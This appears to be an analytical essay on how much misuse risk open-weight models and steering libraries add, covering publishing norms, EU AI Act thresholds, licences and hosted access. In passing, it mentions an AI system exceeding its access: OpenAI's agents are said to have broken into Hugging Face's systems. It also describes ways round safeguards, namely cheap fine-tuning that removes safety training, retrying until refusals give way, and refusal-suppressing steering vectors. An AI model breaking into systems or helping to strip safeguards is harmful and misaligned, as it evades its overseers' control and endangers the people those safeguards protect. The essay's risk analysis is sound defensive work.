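A second argument is that interpretability good enough to make models safer will probably also help to make them more capable, because someone who understands a system better can usually improve it. The 2023 forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* set out this worry, and several people in the field were asked to respond. Interpretability had produced few such gains by then, perhaps only because it wasn't yet good enough to be useful for anything.

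The post proposed "differential publishing", in which researchers would publish work widely unless it had a high potential to advance capabilities. They would first show that work to a few trusted people and organisations. The post also warned that a small number of decisions carry most of the risk. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore little evidence that a sixth, major one would be safe.

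One concrete case dates from December 2022, when a paper introduced H3, an alternative to the attention mechanism in transformers, and credited Anthropic's research on induction heads as an inspiration. *Interpretability externalities case study* explains that H3 mattered because its computation grows with n log n, where n is the length of the text, while attention's grows with n². For 100,000 tokens, n² is 10 billion and n log₂ n is about 1.7 million, some 6,000 times less. H3 may need more computation per step, which would make the real reduction smaller. A commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability, but that none of their claimed advances had made it into the best models. The commenter conceded that one exception could have a very large effect.

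Neel Nanda thought researchers should worry more about which projects to choose than about whether to publish them, since work that would do direct harm if published is mostly not worth doing. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, because an unmentored first project is very unlikely to advance capabilities by accident. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of caution about AI, would have preferred a large community whose members shared findings freely but only with each other, and promised not to use them to build stronger models, though he admitted he would need "magic coordination powers" to create it.

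Secrecy can also slow the tools' improvement. Another participant quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to cars and programming libraries, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* later defended the field's usefulness by arguing that close study of attention had led to many fundamental improvements in models. If that is right, the worry from 2023 was also better founded than several respondents thought.

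Most of this debate is about laboratories building stronger models, not hobbyists using steering vectors. It gives a good reason to think twice before publishing a deep insight into how transformers work, but a much weaker reason to withhold a library that adds a vector to an activation, because the formula has been public for years. *Qwen-Scope* addresses misuse directly, and ends by admitting that interpretability research doesn't yet provide sufficient safeguards against it. The Qwen Team released the dictionaries anyway.

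### The weights matter more than the tools

The third argument is that releasing the weights is the decision that matters, because fine-tuning could already remove safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about 100 examples. Once someone uploads the altered model, using it takes no more skill than downloading any other model. A steering vector is slightly less convenient, because every user has to run code that applies it.

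A vector that removes refusals adds nothing to a model that doesn't refuse, and some of the strongest open models barely do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two of them on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

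This argument is strong for a determined abuser, for whom $200 is no obstacle, but weaker for people with less money, skill or patience. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model can cost up to $200 and takes some experience, whereas a steering vector for a small model costs about 5 cents, and steering on Neuronpedia requires only moving a slider. Even though experts never needed such tools, they could increase misuse if many people would misuse a model only when it is easy.

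### When small additions add up

Open image models are a precedent for this fourth argument. People could make fake sexual images of real people with Photoshop long before generative AI, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images of women. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, still judged that open image models had added considerable risk. People could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, non-experts could use it on a phone or laptop.

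The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a large increase in overall risk. For example, if each new release raised the risk by 2% compared with the one before, 35 releases would double it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle path on open weights, argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety.

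The models that people can steer are also getting stronger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other measurements differ somewhat, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several.

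| Measurement | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are mixed on whether open models are steadily catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's gap for hacking narrowed, but its range slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking in its time.

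Open models may also be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the real lag is closer to eight months than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

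For someone with one gaming card, the lag behind the frontier is longer, because the largest open models won't fit on it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier within a year. Even so, a home user may soon be able to steer a model about as capable as the best ones of the year before.

The best reply to the fourth argument is that steering doesn't teach a model anything. It can make a model more willing to use what it knows, but it can't supply a missing step in an attack, and stronger steering tends to make answers worse. In AISI's hacking tests, unwillingness was hardly an obstacle. The growing risk comes mainly from the models' capabilities, and a steering library adds to it only when a model is able to help, refuses to, and easier methods can't overcome the refusal.

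### A steering library, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working out marginal risk: describe the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and the remaining uncertainty. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They wrote the framework for open models, but it works well enough for a steering library.

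Assessing the threat requires specifying an actor and a method. Suppose a person with one rented GPU and no training experience downloads an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and uses the library to get instructions for something harmful that the chatbot normally refuses to explain. An intelligence agency would need a separate, less interesting analysis, because its staff can write the dozen lines of steering code themselves.

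Without the library, this person could still use a search engine, reword the request, choose a model that refuses less, or download a copy that somebody else has already fine-tuned. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which using a language model didn't significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. The models in those studies are now more than two years old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

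Many existing defences don't depend on the model. A spam filter can block a scam email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a security update protects a computer against an attack planned by either. The library weakens the model's refusals, which are the one defence inside the model, but leaves these other defences unchanged.

The usual steering experiments don't measure added risk, because they compare a steered model with the original rather than with the alternatives a misuser already has. In the test by Xiong and colleagues, steering raised the number of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered from 8 to 154 out of 400, which is a good measure of the vector's effect on the model. But if the same person can download an altered copy that answers 300, the steering library adds nothing they lacked, and the marginal risk is close to zero. If no such copy exists and they can't fine-tune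 the model themselves, the extra 146 answers are the right starting point for estimating the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing alternatives either.

To reduce the added risk, a developer can test a model under steering before releasing it, and a company that hosts the model can filter its answers, but nobody can do much about a private copy. A steering vector for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B contains about 131,000 numbers and takes up some 260 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. People could easily share such files, and nobody could recall them.

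The largest uncertainty is how many people would misuse steering today if they had the skill. If AI coding tools can do the programming, a steering library matters less, because anyone can ask for the code. Lin reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, built a new steering app from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no corrections.

Assessments like this also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically finding software vulnerabilities as low, and knew of no evidence that attackers had used them successfully. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release. Researchers ran this test without steering the model, but the result is hard to reconcile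 with a low rating.

A general steering library seems to add little risk. A ready-made vector that removes refusals from a strong model could add more, especially if no easier method works on that model. Even then, the framework isn't enough to decide whether to release the vector, because it doesn't compare benefits with risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What EU law asks of people who modify models

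Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market under its own name is the model's provider. Providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, summarised in its *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original model. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

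Steering uses far less compute than that limit. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²². According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's guide, modifiers should use this lower figure as the limit if they can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. (For the largest models, which the law treats as a systemic risk, the limit is 100 times higher.) An A100 GPU performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and can find a steering vector in less than a minute. That is under 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a person would have to compute nearly two million vectors to reach the limit.

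Large interpretability projects also stay below the permitted share of computing. Google's first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, which is less than half the permitted share. Training an SAE doesn't change the language model anyway.

The limit is based on computing, which is a poor guide to danger. At $3 an hour, $200 buys about 67 hours on an H100, or roughly 10²⁰ operations. The limit for becoming a provider is over 300 times higher, yet a similar sum of money was enough to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. The rule therefore treats someone who removes a model's safety training much like someone who steers it to write in a different style.

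A stricter reading is possible. As Freshfields explains, the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the European Commission assumes that it does once it reaches the one-third figure. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. A hobbyist who steers a downloaded model at home needn't worry about this part of the Act, though criminal law still applies to whatever they do with the output.

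Developers of open-weight models have more to do. The AI Act excuses them from some paperwork if the licence is truly free and open-source and the model isn't a systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is a systemic risk. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. It doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

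### Licences and their enforcement

A licence can forbid things that the law allows. The Qwen Team's notice in *Qwen-Scope* bans interfering with a model's capabilities except for scientific research. Read literally, this would rule out steering a Qwen model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge as a joke. The notice also makes violators bear all legal liability and reserves the final interpretation for the project's owner, but it doesn't explain how the owner would find out about a violation.

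Kapoor and colleagues say use restrictions on open models are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore, because the developer doesn't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy. Limits on who may download a model have worked no better. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights soon became available to practically anyone.

It is unclear whether any developer has enforced such a term against someone for steering a downloaded model. A licence probably has most effect on companies, which have lawyers, assets and a public name, and on hosting services, which know which models they run. It may make a legitimate business more careful, but it is unlikely to stop a scammer who works alone.

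### Between full openness and restriction

Several proposals try to limit misuse of open models while keeping their benefits. One is to make the models harder to tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends selecting training data carefully, since users of an open model can switch off any external filter. In principle, if a model has never learned how to make a dangerous pathogen, a steering vector that suppresses refusals can't bring out that knowledge, and an abuser would have to train the model on it first. The document presents this as a research goal and reports no results. A model with less knowledge of pathogens would also be less useful to biologists.

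The same document recommends that developers test open models under malicious fine-tuning before release. They should also test steering, because doing so costs very little and training that protects a model against fine-tuning may not protect it against steering. If a model resisted fine-tuning but could still be misused with a steering vector, steering tools would matter much more than they do now.

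A second proposal is to release models in stages. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available before it published the weights, which let outsiders test the model while the company could still change its mind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes scaling the testing to the model's capability, with the most intensive testing and outside audits for any open release that surpasses the best closed models. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes treating advanced open models separately, because even the ten most downloaded open models differ widely in what they can do. Rules like these would not affect a student who steers a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

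AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a short window in which defenders can prepare, but the delay helps only if they use it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, thinks open models also help defenders. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic of openly releasing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this argument is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, and one well-staffed technology company defending itself with an open model is weak evidence that others could.

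The third proposal is hosted access, in which people steer a model on someone else's server and the host keeps a record. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes different levels of access for different users. Goodfire tried a simple version when it withheld dangerous features from the public and let safety researchers apply for access to them. AISI points out that monitoring and banning users both require control over access to the model. The host of an open-weight model therefore can't monitor or ban people who download the model and run it themselves.

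Hosted access makes more sense for closed models, whose owners have so far offered almost no steering to outsiders. A company could let approved researchers read and change activations on its servers, and withdraw access if someone abused it. This would still carry risk, since researchers have already removed a closed model's safety training through its owner's fine-tuning service. The logs would also be hard to interpret, because a host that sees only the requests may not be able to tell attackers from defenders. Kapoor and colleagues note that both look for the same things when they search for software vulnerabilities.
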